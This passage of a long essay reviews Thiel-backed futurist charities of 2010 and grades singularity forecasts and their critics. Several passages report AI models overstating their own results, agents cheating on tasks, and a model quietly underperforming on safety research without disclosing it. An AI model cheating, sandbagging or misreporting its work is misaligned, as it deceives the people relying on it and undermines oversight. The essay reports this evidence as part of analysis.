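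Outsiders could check parts of this programme from the start, because researchers can test whether a treatment removes a particular kind of damage from cells or animals long before anybody knows whether it extends human life. In 2005 the magazine Technology Review and a foundation that supported de Grey offered $20,000 to any biologist who could show that SENS was too wrong to deserve serious debate. The specialist judges decided the following year that nobody had done so, but they also considered the plan unproven.

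Siviq's *Lifespan Research Institution*, a database page compiled from the charity's tax filings, shows how irregular its income was.

| Period | Income | Spending | Net assets at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $14.6 million | $3.0 million | $12.2 million |
| 2013–2020 | $24.9 million | $33.8 million | $3.4 million |
| 2021 | $30.2 million | $7.5 million | $26.1 million |
| 2022–2024 | $3.9 million | $21.6 million | $8.7 million |

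SENS received $73.6 million over these thirteen years, 61 percent of it in 2012 and 2021. From 2013 to 2020 it spent about $9 million more than it took in, so the money from 2012 paid for much of its work in those years. It spent almost $69 million from 2010 to 2024.

In its filing for 2024, the charity described two lines of research in its own laboratory, one on mutations in mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, and the other on the ageing of the immune system. Together they contained thirteen subprojects, and both had produced published work. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of SENS Research Foundation* also covers companies that grew out of the programme. A donor can therefore point to real science, which other biologists can repeat or refute. But SENS promised treatments that people could use, and by late 2026 nobody had a therapy that reversed human ageing.

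The charity also depended heavily on de Grey. In August 2021, Laura Deming and Celine Halioua, who by then ran longevity businesses, publicly accused him of having sexually harassed them years earlier. According to Fierce Biotech's *Independent report confirms sexual harassment claims against anti-aging researcher de Grey*, Deming said she had been 17 at the time, and Halioua said he had pressured her at a dinner to have sex with donors. Halioua had received scholarship funding from SENS.

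The board put de Grey on leave and hired a law firm to investigate. Endpoints News' *Anti-aging research foundation sacks CSO Aubrey de Grey* reported that the board fired him after learning that he had indirectly tried to pressure one of the participants. De Grey replied that he had only asked a mutual friend to encourage Halioua to identify the people who were really guilty. According to Akst's *Aubrey de Grey on Leave After Sexual Harassment Allegations*, the investigators concluded in September that he had sexually harassed both women.

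*Investigation of Dr. Aubrey de Grey Concludes*, an article on the website Lifespan.io, gives a milder account, in which the report found that de Grey "may have" acted improperly on two occasions and appeared to have had no part in withdrawing Halioua's scholarship. A second investigation, according to the article, reported possible "limited boundary-crossing" and unprofessional behaviour over twelve years. The site's publisher disclosed that SENS was a longtime ally and that de Grey sat on the publisher's scientific advisory board. The article also quotes Kevin Perrott, a SENS board member who wanted de Grey to return because no other brain could "handle all the science" in the same way, which, if true, would mean that donors had spent years supporting a programme only one person fully understood.

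SENS's income fell sharply after 2021, but the scandal may not be the main reason, because its income had also been low in the years after its 2012 windfall. In 2024 it received only $419,258 in contributions and spent $737,548 on fundraising. About $1 million of its reported income that year came from cancelling a grant it owed, not from new money. It cancelled the grant because the recipient had not met the reporting conditions.

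That October, SENS merged with the charity behind Lifespan.io to form the Lifespan Research Institute. The institute promised in *lifespan.io and SENS Research Foundation Unite* (2024) to continue both research and outreach. It ended the year with enough money to last about sixteen months at that year's rate of spending.

### Floating towns

Patri Friedman and Wayne Gramlich founded the Seasteading Institute in April 2008 to build floating communities on the high seas. A vessel more than 200 nautical miles from shore is subject mainly to the laws of the country whose flag it flies. Friedman and Gramlich thought settlers could try out new forms of government there, and that people who disliked the rules could move to another platform. Thiel pledged $500,000 at the start.

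The founders hoped to float a prototype in San Francisco Bay by 2010 and a full seastead by 2014. Friedman opened Thiel's event in December 2010, a little over three weeks before the first deadline. By then the institute had patented a design for a 200-person floating resort, and Friedman had started a festival where people practised living on boats and makeshift platforms. PMI's *Making Waves* notes that the prototype never materialised, and the institute also missed the 2014 target.

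Thiel's donations totalled $1.7 million, and he resigned from the institute's board in 2011, according to Conan in *Pacific News Minute*. ASEE Prism, an engineering education magazine, reports that Thiel later told a New York Times columnist that floating cities were "not quite feasible from an engineering perspective" and still very far in the future.

In 2013 the institute changed its plan and decided to build in a country's territorial waters, where the engineering would be simpler and people and supplies could reach the site more easily. It raised $27,082 from 291 people for a study by a Dutch engineering firm, and in January 2017 it signed a memorandum of understanding with the government of French Polynesia. A new company, Blue Frontiers, was to build a floating island of 7,500 square metres in a lagoon near Tahiti, ready for as many as 300 residents by 2020.

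The change solved one problem but gave up the main advantage of the original idea, which was living beyond the reach of governments. Seasteaders now needed a government's permission. Residents objected, an opposition politician called for the government to withdraw, and in February 2018 the government declared the deal void, as reported in RNZ's *French Polynesia sinks floating island project* (2018). The government said the agreement had no legal force and had expired at the end of 2017.

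The project's backers said in June 2018 that several mayors had contacted them about hosting it, according to RNZ's *Floating island backers say French Polynesia project still on* (2018). That November they tried to raise $3 million in cryptocurrency and failed. The Seasteading Institute now describes the project as postponed indefinitely and says that the remaining funds were returned. It blames misinformation spread by a small minority, political fighting and a crash in cryptocurrency prices. Pesch observed that promoters of disappointing technologies often blame circumstances, but the institute had chosen a plan that could not survive local opposition.

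Seasteading still attracts money. In November 2026 Palmer Luckey, who co-founded the weapons company Anduril, announced a seastead called SLAB with a design life of 1,000 years. According to *Palmer Luckey reveals SLAB seastead for U.S. industry* (Fox and Lion, 2026), he wants to offer industries such as metal processing and oil refining space that is cheaper than land and free of state and local laws. He said that he and some friends had funded it at a valuation of $1 billion in 2017, and that it still had "a long way to go". He also complained that journalists were about to call it a floating data centre, according to *Palmer Luckey says his SLAB seastead is 'way cooler'* (Dent, 2026).

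SLAB could count as a late success for the Seasteading Institute, which did much to popularise the idea, but only if Luckey built it and there was evidence that he got the idea or the engineering from the institute. Even then, a floating factory would be different from the self-governing towns that Friedman described to Thiel's guests.

### Singularity University

Singularity University depended less on a future invention than SENS or the Seasteading Institute did. It could begin teaching at once, through its original ten-week summer programme on applying new technologies to global problems and through shorter courses it sold to executives. Fees and enrolment figures show only that people wanted to attend, but outsiders could have checked whether the teaching worked by following its students and comparing them with similar applicants it had turned away.

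The school started as a non-profit and later became a benefit corporation, a company whose legal purposes include public good as well as profit. Google supported the summer programme. In February 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek published an article about past accusations against people at the school and the loss of Google's money. The chief executive replied in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article* (Nail, 2018).

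Rob Nail wrote that Google had reduced its funding for the summer programme, and the school had dismissed fourteen staff, because the school had already decided to postpone and redesign the programme. He added that Google still supported another of the school's projects. He said that many of the accusations concerned a "predecessor organization" and people who had left, and that outside audits had repeatedly found the school's employment practices compliant. But the school had kept its name when it became a company, and Nail had run it since about 2011, so the school could not attribute all of its past to a predecessor.

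In November 2019 Nail resigned and the school announced further job cuts. Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits* relays a Bloomberg report that called this part of "an extended decline", during which Google had ended its yearly grant and people had alleged discrimination, embezzlement and sexual assault. Nail had disputed some of the earlier coverage, but he confirmed that the school had suspended its best-known programme and cut staff.

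Diamandis attracted separate criticism in January 2021 for Abundance 360, his conference for entrepreneurs. He held it in person despite a stay-at-home order in southern California, and at least twenty people caught Covid-19. The Open Notebook's *Storygram* (2021) discusses the MIT Technology Review investigation that revealed this, and puts the ticket price at $30,000. According to The Independent's *Dozens catch Covid at indoor conference*, the organisers had planned a fully virtual event but then admitted about eighty guests to the offices of the X Prize Foundation. The foundation was running a $6 million competition for better Covid tests at the time. The outbreak shows poor judgement by someone who led two of Thiel's eight groups, but it has no bearing on whether either group's method worked.

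The school was still operating in August 2025, when it announced a series of online courses, beginning with an "Exponential Primer" taught by Diamandis (Singularity University, 2025). The courses give more people access to the teaching, but they are very different from a summer programme meant to solve the world's largest problems. Some of the students may have gone on to invent the future, as Fruchterman hoped, but checking this would require a record of what all of them did, including those who never appear in publicity.

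### Prizes, complexity, nanotechnology and transhumanism

The X Prize Foundation had the clearest method of the eight. It announces a reward for reaching a target and pays only if a team reaches it. It had already paid $10 million in 2004, when a team led by the aircraft designer Burt Rutan twice flew a privately built craft into space. Fruchterman loved that competition but doubted that prizes would work for most social problems.

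One of the X Prize Foundation's goals in 2010 was to make it cheaper to sequence a human genome. Under the final rules, $10 million would go to a team that accurately sequenced the genomes of a hundred centenarians within thirty days, for no more than $1,000 per genome. The foundation cancelled the competition in 2013 because companies were rapidly cutting costs without it. The technology arrived much as promised, but the prize had made little difference. A Google-funded competition to land a private spacecraft on the Moon ended in 2018 with no winner, although five teams had shared $5.25 million in 2015 for reaching technical milestones.

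The Santa Fe Institute had studied complex systems since 1984, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, a Nobel laureate, represented it at Thiel's event. It could show donors published research that other scientists could assess. Fruchterman knew of a practical use for its work because Benetech's chief scientist had spent time there working on how to study large-scale human rights violations. The institute remains a research centre. Its record suggests that unusual research can meet ordinary academic standards, but it had met them long before Thiel recommended it.

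The Foresight Institute promoted nanotechnology. Its president, Christine Peterson, hoped this would eventually lead to tiny devices that could repair the body cell by cell, and praised Thiel for giving up "the emotional satisfaction of a near-term payoff". She set no date for the devices, and nobody has built them. Foresight has had more success at recognising promising scientists. It gave its annual Feynman Prize to the protein designer David Baker in 2004 and the chemist Fraser Stoddart in 2007, years before either won a Nobel Prize. Both would probably have done the same work without Foresight's prize.

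Humanity+ campaigned for the use of technology to extend human abilities. It aimed to spread a set of ideas, and it offered donors no result that would show whether those ideas were right. A survey could measure whether more people had come to share them, but researchers would still have to separate the association's influence from that of films, books and the technologies themselves.

### The eight groups compared

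| Group | Promise in 2010 | What outsiders could check | Money on record | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENS Foundation | Treatments to reverse ageing | Experiments on particular kinds of damage | $73.6 million, 2012–2024 | Published research, no treatment for human ageing, founder dismissed, merger in 2024 |
| Seasteading Institute | Self-governing towns at sea | Dated prototypes | $1.7 million from Thiel | Missed its dates, and the Tahiti project collapsed in 2018 |
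| Singularity University | Leaders trained to solve global problems | Students' later work | Fees and grants, no comparable total | Lost Google's grant and cut staff, now sells online courses |
| X Prize Foundation | Cheaper genome sequencing, among other goals | Targets with fixed rules | $10 million offered for the genome prize | Genome prize cancelled, main Moon prize unclaimed |
| Santa Fe Institute | Research on complex systems | Published papers | No comparable total | Continued as a research centre |
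| Foresight Institute | Progress towards machines that repair cells | Scientific advances, but no dated goal | Gifts from Thiel, no comparable total | Recognised good research early, no such machines |
| Humanity+ | Wider support for transhumanism | Little beyond its activities | No comparable total | No result that could settle its claims |
| Singularity Institute | A theory of Friendly AI | Mathematical results | At least $1.6 million from the Thiel Foundation | Some theorems, then a turn to public warnings |

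By late 2026, none of the eight groups had achieved the kind of breakthrough it had described to donors. The Santa Fe Institute has the best record, but it had promised steady research rather than a breakthrough. Genome sequencing did become cheap, but without the prize meant to encourage it.

A checkable method let donors see when a group had failed and stop funding it, though it did not make the group successful. Anyone could see that there was no seastead in San Francisco Bay at the end of 2010, and Thiel left the Seasteading Institute's board the following year. The X Prize Foundation could cancel a competition when the reason for it disappeared. A donor to Humanity+, by contrast, could wait indefinitely without learning that anything had gone wrong.

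SENS shows why tests of individual steps are not enough. Its scientists could publish successful experiments for years without bringing the treatments any closer. A donor would have needed intermediate goals linking the experiments to the treatments, such as a substantial increase in the remaining lifespan of old mice, each with a date and a budget.

Eight groups are too small a sample to refute Thiel's strategy. If each group had an independent one-in-ten chance of a major success, the chance that all eight would fail would be 0.9^8, or 43 percent. If each had a one-in-three chance, it would be about 4 percent. The results are therefore evidence that a donor was wrong to expect several of these groups to succeed, but they hardly count against expecting a single success from a much longer list.

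Thiel also chose the groups himself, partly from those he already supported, so they are not a representative sample of futurist charities. Two had substantial achievements before 2010, which makes the list look safer than one of only new ventures. There is no comparison group either. Judging whether Thiel chose well would require a similar list of projects that he rejected, or that a more conventional donor supported in the same year.

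Counting only stated goals can also miss the largest effects. In 2010, people around the Singularity Institute helped DeepMind's founders meet Thiel, but anyone judging the institute by its theory of Friendly AI would have left that out. Some benefits may take longer than sixteen years to appear. Fruchterman allowed up to three decades, so the final count would have to wait until 2040.

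## Forecasts by advocates and critics, checked in late 2026

Many of the forecasts behind these projects can already be judged because their dates have passed. Advocates and critics both made forecasts, and both should be held equally strictly to their wording and dates.

### Early dates for the singularity

According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, wrote in 1962 that a computer able to design a better computer would probably exist by 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

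Yudkowsky's earliest dates were partly hopes. In a September 1999 mailing-list message, he wrote that other AI researchers would need until 2020 if he wasn't "running things", and that he would like to finish by 2005. A few months later, when he set the 2010 deadline in his plan for the institute, he warned that supporters could not count on finishing by 2005 or on having until 2020.

By January 2001 Yudkowsky was treating the deadline as a forecast. A reader, Jim Fehlinger, recalled that Yudkowsky's date had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. Yudkowsky replied that the range still went up to 2020, but that Fehlinger could rely on 2025 because it was now so "ridiculously far beyond" the expected date.

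His main reason was that he had worked out "how to build the darn thing myself" on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Neurons fire only about 200 times a second, so he reasoned that the brain needs its huge number of parallel parts mainly to make up for being slow, a problem a fast chip would not have. He also said nanotechnology was moving faster than he had expected. He never built the machine, and companies now train their best models on enormous clusters of specialised chips.

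Vinge was more cautious and has done better so far. In *The Technological Singularity* (2010), his notes for a talk at an AI conference, he kept to the range he had given in 1993.

| Forecaster | Date for the singularity or its trigger | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | Likely by 1978 | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 and 2010 | Between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | 2020 without him, 2005 if he had his way | Missed |
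| Yudkowsky, 2001 | About 2008, and 2020 at the latest | Missed |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI by 2029, singularity by 2045 | Open |

Yudkowsky's first forecast, of what other people would do without him, was closer than his second, a date he chose after deciding he could do it himself. The institute's first donors began giving three months after the second forecast, and were paying for the less accurate of the two.

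### Kurzweil's marks

Since neither of Kurzweil's main dates has arrived, his reputation as a forecaster depends on older predictions, especially those for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 of them. He marked 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups give his well-known figure of 86 percent. Nine months earlier he had counted 108 predictions in the same book and marked 102 right, or 94 percent.

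Other graders were much harsher. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the predictions into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group of volunteers did a separate assessment. Luu, a blogger who graded several famous futurists, used Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions.

| Grader | Predictions | Right or mostly right |
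|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42%, with 46% wrong |
| Second group of volunteers | Also for 2009 | 30%, with 57% wrong |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% |

Luu's figure covers a different set of predictions, but the other four concern the same book. Much of the gap between them comes from how generously each grader read it. Kurzweil had written that people would commonly have computers in their clothing and jewellery. He marked this correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore small iPods as pins. He also gave himself credit for displays that project images onto the eye, arguing that a few existed and he hadn't said they would be common.

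In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), the science journalist John Rennie showed how a loose reading can make a forecast trivial. Kurzweil told an audience in 2005 that computers would disappear by 2010. If he meant only that small devices would take over many of their functions, much of the audience probably already carried such devices. Rennie also found a passage in Kurzweil's 1999 book in which an imaginary interviewer from the future tells him that new drugs have ended most forms of cancer as a major killer. Kurzweil replies that he had not been willing to predict that. The passage would have let him claim credit if such drugs had arrived, but he could not be charged with a failed forecast when they didn't.

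Kurzweil marked a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a few years, because the book made its predictions by decade.

Graders also have to decide what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A grader who counts this as one prediction marks it wrong, while one who counts it as two gives him 50 percent, because local roads did stay mostly conventional. If a passage makes three independent claims, each with a 70 percent chance of being right, his expected score is 70 percent when the claims are graded separately, but only 34 percent (0.7³) when all three must be right.

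These marks can't be compared with how well an informed person would have done in 1999, because nobody has that baseline. Armstrong thought even 30 percent was much better than chance for such varied and specific claims, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". One reader who had graded the predictions himself thought Kurzweil did better on software than on hardware or biology.

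The record is worst in biology. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year annually. Luu found that the actual annual gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2024 Kurzweil was predicting the same milestone for 2029. Trust in his date for AI is therefore not a reason to trust his date for living indefinitely.

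### Did powerful AI come?

*The Singularity Prophets*, published in Current Affairs in July 2020, was typical of press verdicts on the previous two decades of AI promises. It called them commercially successful but "empty in delivering on their utopian promises", and said computers were "nowhere near proficient" at writing for the magazine.

Powerful AI has now arrived, although much later than Yudkowsky expected. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (November 2026) reported 41.3 percent for its new model.

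AI has also solved famous problems in mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (October 2026) describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which limits how well computers can approximate the answers to many hard problems. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI (October 2026) published a proof that settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before.

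The Current Affairs writer was wrong about how soon machines would write well. But the article's main complaint was that companies used AI to sell things, watch people and underpay workers, and improvements in the models do not refute it.

Horgan, an early critic of Kurzweil, admitted his mistake in *The Singularity Cult* (2025), writing that "ChatGPT caught me by surprise". He used to find the movement funny and now finds it frightening, partly because some of the world's richest men have taken it up. Yet he stands by his 2008 advice that engineers should work on the world's problems instead of "escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies". He wrote that he had seen no breakthroughs against cancer or mental illness since then, and that science's limits were "as evident as ever".

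The proofs came within about a year, so that last remark now looks hasty, at least for mathematics. Cancer specialists would also point to the immune therapies introduced since 2008. But Horgan was right to separate progress in computing from progress against death, and Kurzweil has since moved back his date for longevity, which supports Horgan's distinction.

### Did it come by the advocates' methods?

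In his 2000 plan, Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to need "original, brilliant coding" and extensive architectural design. He rejected the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough. Today's developers come much closer to that approach, applying a few general training methods to vast amounts of data with as many chips as they can get. He was right, though, to call source code the "natural domain of AI".

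Kurzweil put more weight on computing power, and did better on this point. But according to IEEE Spectrum, he expected researchers to reach human-level AI by reverse engineering the brain, and he bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass as human by 2029. If he wins, the machine's builders probably won't have reverse engineered the brain.

The critics' best forecast came from the advisers in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), who doubted that MIRI's mathematics would help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. The forecast has held up so far, though the period runs until 2036. Unlike most forecasters on either side, the advisers stated their condition in advance and gave a date.

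Karnofsky's 2012 prediction that AGI would be a tool by default was less accurate, since companies soon turned their chatbots into agents. He also thought programmers could keep the calculation separate from the report to the user, so he saw "no reason to expect" the report to be deceptive. But nobody writes a separate reporting step in a trained neural network. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method, and both overstated their results.

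Karnofsky also doubted that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own source code, and so far he has been right. He expected the important kind of self-improvement to arrive with a strong AGI or after it. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November 2026. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. A version of Good's feedback loop has therefore already begun, but it still depends on a company's human staff and thousands of chips.

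### Does their account of the dangers fit?

After 2002, Yudkowsky warned that a capable machine could pursue goals its makers did not want. Karnofsky was over 90 percent confident that the "Friendly" distinction would prove irrelevant, partly because making a machine intelligent and making it behave well might be much the same task.

Recent tests suggest that making a model capable and making it honest are different jobs. In *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), the security company Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Both are capable commercial models, so a customer can't tell from a model's capability alone whether it will do the work honestly.

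Whether Karnofsky's forecast was right still depends on how it is read, as with Kurzweil's forecasts. He may have meant the institute's own version of the distinction, in which designers write down a goal for the machine and prove that it is safe. Developers don't build their leading models that way, so in that sense he was right. If he meant the broader question of whether a machine's aims match what people want, he was wrong, because companies now employ teams to work on it.

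The Brier score, a standard way to grade probabilities, shows how much the reading matters:

score = (probability given − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 on the narrow reading and 0.81 on the broad one. Someone who had simply said 50 percent would have scored 0.25 on either. A single miss doesn't make Karnofsky a bad forecaster, since a person who says 90 percent ought to be wrong one time in ten.

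Other misbehaviour fits neither side's forecasts. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) compared matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. GPT-6 Astra completed about 16 percent of the graded items when the stated purpose was to make AI more capable and about 10 percent when it was safety, without disclosing that it was holding back. The drop went along with ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI could not find the exact cause. In 2001 Yudkowsky had stressed that an AI would have no complex tendencies unless its programmers put them there, but no programmer had intended this one. Still, the behaviour looked more like quiet reluctance to do the work than the single-minded pursuit of a goal.

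The evidence therefore supports the modest form of the warning, that developers can build very capable systems without getting the behaviour they want. It has much less bearing on the strong form, that a superhuman AI without a special design would almost certainly kill everyone. A model that cheats on a coding task is far from able to defeat humanity, and nobody has yet built the kind of AI that the strong form describes.

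Karnofsky's views have changed a lot since 2012. He now works at Anthropic, and told Wiblin in a podcast interview that humanity was handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible, but he gave roughly even odds that things would go well.

### Thorstad's argument against the singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad wrote *Against the singularity hypothesis* about the intelligence explosion itself. In a summary of the paper, Riley Harris describes the hypothesis as the claim that self-improving AI will take years at most to become many times more intelligent than the cleverest human. Thorstad thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and gives several reasons to doubt it:

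- **Ideas get harder to find.** Chipmakers kept doubling the power of their hardware between 1971 and 2014, but only by spending far more on research. By one estimate, the productivity of that research fell eighteen-fold.
- **The slowest part sets the pace.** AI progress needs better search, computation, storage and much else, so one stubborn component can hold up the rest.
- **Physics and money impose limits.** Each further step in packing transistors together costs more and takes more energy.
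- **Better hardware brings smaller gains in performance.** The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, an increase of about 33 million times, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad also finds the arguments for an intelligence explosion weak. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that an increase in intelligence always produces at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who was somewhat cleverer than the average person but could design vastly better machines. Thorstad replies that this example shows the rule holding at one level of intelligence, while an explosion requires it to hold at each higher level as well.

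A commenter on Harris's summary objected that standard economic models allow explosive growth even when ideas keep getting harder to find, provided that AI can do most of the work and the proceeds can buy more AI. A simplified version shows how. Let S be the level of AI, E the research effort, and b the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Then

growth rate of S = E / S^b.

Suppose b is 0.5. With a fixed human staff, growth halves by the time S quadruples. But if AI does the research, and E rises in proportion to S, the growth rate becomes S^(1−b), which doubles when S quadruples. If b is 1.5, growth halves even with AI doing the research. Whether an explosion is possible therefore depends on how steeply returns diminish, and Thorstad agreed in his reply that diminishing returns don't by themselves rule one out.

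The new evidence bears mainly on his first and last reasons. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, November 2026) examines how well OpenAI's base models predict unseen text. The models' error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas the usual scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. This is hard to reconcile with steadily shrinking returns. However, companies were also spending much more on chips, so the figure doesn't isolate the return on each unit of effort.

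Epoch AI's experiment supports Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. After thousands of dollars' worth of trials, one model achieved 15 percent of the gain from a recent human-designed training method, and the other achieved 2 percent. Inventing new methods may be the slow part of the work, even when AI does the rest quickly. These results have no bearing on the limits on energy, chips and money.

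Thorstad also distinguishes accelerated growth, which has jumped to a higher rate, from accelerating growth, whose rate keeps rising. METR's finding that Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as before shows accelerated growth. An intelligence explosion requires accelerating growth, so the pace would have to keep doubling without a matching increase in chips and staff.

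## Criticism of the donors and the credibility of the warnings, 2022–2026

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, and several groups working on the dangers of AI lost a major funder. FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, had known the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill since 2012, when MacAskill advised him to earn a lot of money and give it away. MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, also championed longtermism, the view that protecting humanity's long-term future is a moral priority. Longtermists rank AI among the gravest threats to that future.

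Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, reports that FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, MacAskill's main organisation, and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he advised. It had committed roughly $7 million more for fellowships, prizes and the like at groups connected with him. MacAskill also advised the Future Fund, and he and four colleagues resigned the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy.

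Recipients stopped getting the money FTX had promised, and FTX's creditors could also demand the return of money already paid, because bankruptcy law lets them recover some gifts a failing company makes before it collapses. For example, a group that had been promised $1 million, received $400,000 and spent $300,000 would lose the other $600,000 and might owe $400,000 with only $100,000 in the bank. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism, later agreed to pay back about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

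A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023. His crime is relevant to the judgement of the people who took his money, though not to whether AI is dangerous. People who asked donors to trust their estimates of remote risks had underrated the more immediate risk he posed. According to a news report that Crary cites, effective altruists had argued about his ethics in 2018, four years before the collapse.

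### From missing methods to convenient beliefs

Before FTX collapsed, the main complaint about the Singularity Institute and similar groups was that nobody could check their methods. Afterwards, critics concentrated on why rich people liked the groups' ideas. Journalists wrote that longtermists flattered their donors and didn't ask where the money came from. Crary thought this criticism was correct but incomplete, and called the suspected fraud "a sideshow to the main event".

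Crary's own argument starts with how longtermists measure good, which is by adding up wellbeing from an impartial standpoint, as if every life, near or far, could go on one scale. She thinks nobody can recognise injustice from that standpoint, because doing so takes knowledge of history and of how particular groups came to suffer. She argues that people who rely on the scale will therefore favour remedies that leave the economic system alone, such as cleaner energy technology without large social change. In her view, this appeals to rich people because it lets them see themselves as humanity's rescuers and spares them questions about how they became rich. She also objects that tax exemptions for foundations cost the public money, while the public has no say in how the foundations spend it.

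The objection about tax applies to any large foundation. The rest of the argument explains why an idea might attract money, but an idea can suit the rich and still be true. Crary also attacks the moral theory separately, so she doesn't rely on that explanation alone. But a person can worry about AI without being a longtermist. Salamon and Jones both counted only people who are already alive, so refuting longtermism would not affect their calculations.

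The donations only partly fit Crary's account, which implies that rich donors mostly pay for ideas that protect their fortunes. In an April talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026) notes that the cryptocurrency inventor Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute $650 million in 2021, and that Elon Musk has given it $14 million. She treats such gifts as a way for the AI industry to buy intellectual respectability. But in 2023 the institute organised an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and Dustin Moskovitz's 2026 gift went to MIRI, which wants governments to halt such work. Neither campaign would help someone who owns shares in AI companies. Musk fits her account better, because he signed the letter and founded an AI company in the same year.

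Crary also disputes the usual history, in which effective altruists began with global poverty and turned to AI later. Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective altruism" in a 2007 post, four years before MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord named their movement, and Ord was active on one of Yudkowsky's blogs by 2009. She concludes from this that longtermism came first. The dates show that the groups were in contact early, but not that concern for the poor grew out of concern about AI, since an argument about poverty that the philosopher Peter Singer published in 1972 inspired many effective altruists.

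In the same talk, Crary said it was unclear why anyone should expect language models to become "agentic", although companies were already selling agents built on them. She meant agency in a demanding sense, the ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it, but a system could do a great deal of damage without that ability.

### Seven movements under one label

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres named the critics' target TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists hope that posthuman minds will spread through space, and the rationalists are the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper in which Gebru and Torres based their case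 on the movements' own writings, investigative journalism and histories of eugenics.

Gebru and Torres say the seven movements have four things in common. They descend from transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed, and many people belong to several of them. Their members expect either paradise or apocalypse. They share discriminatory attitudes, including a fixation on IQ. They are also influential, thanks to tens of billions of dollars from current and former billionaires such as Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Moskovitz, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, adds that people building AGI use the language of "safety" to "evade accountability".

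The most useful part of the paper is its argument about safety, which doesn't depend on what the early transhumanists believed about heredity. Engineers test a product against a list of what it should and shouldn't do. Nobody can write such a list for a machine meant to do everything, so Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can design one to be safe, and they recommend building systems with a defined purpose. Evaluators do test general models on samples of tasks, as Gray Swan did when it looked for cheating in 25 scenarios, but a model that behaves well in all of them may misbehave in the next. Yudkowsky, whom the paper criticises, also thinks that nobody yet knows how to build such a machine safely.

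In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Brennan replied that the label lumps together people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cost lives. Brennan grants that the two share assumptions, such as that human minds are not unique and that AI will strongly shape the future, and that the label helps outsiders notice them. Republicans and Democrats would also look alike to a medieval peasant, because both believe in elections and the right to criticise rulers. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding all of them.

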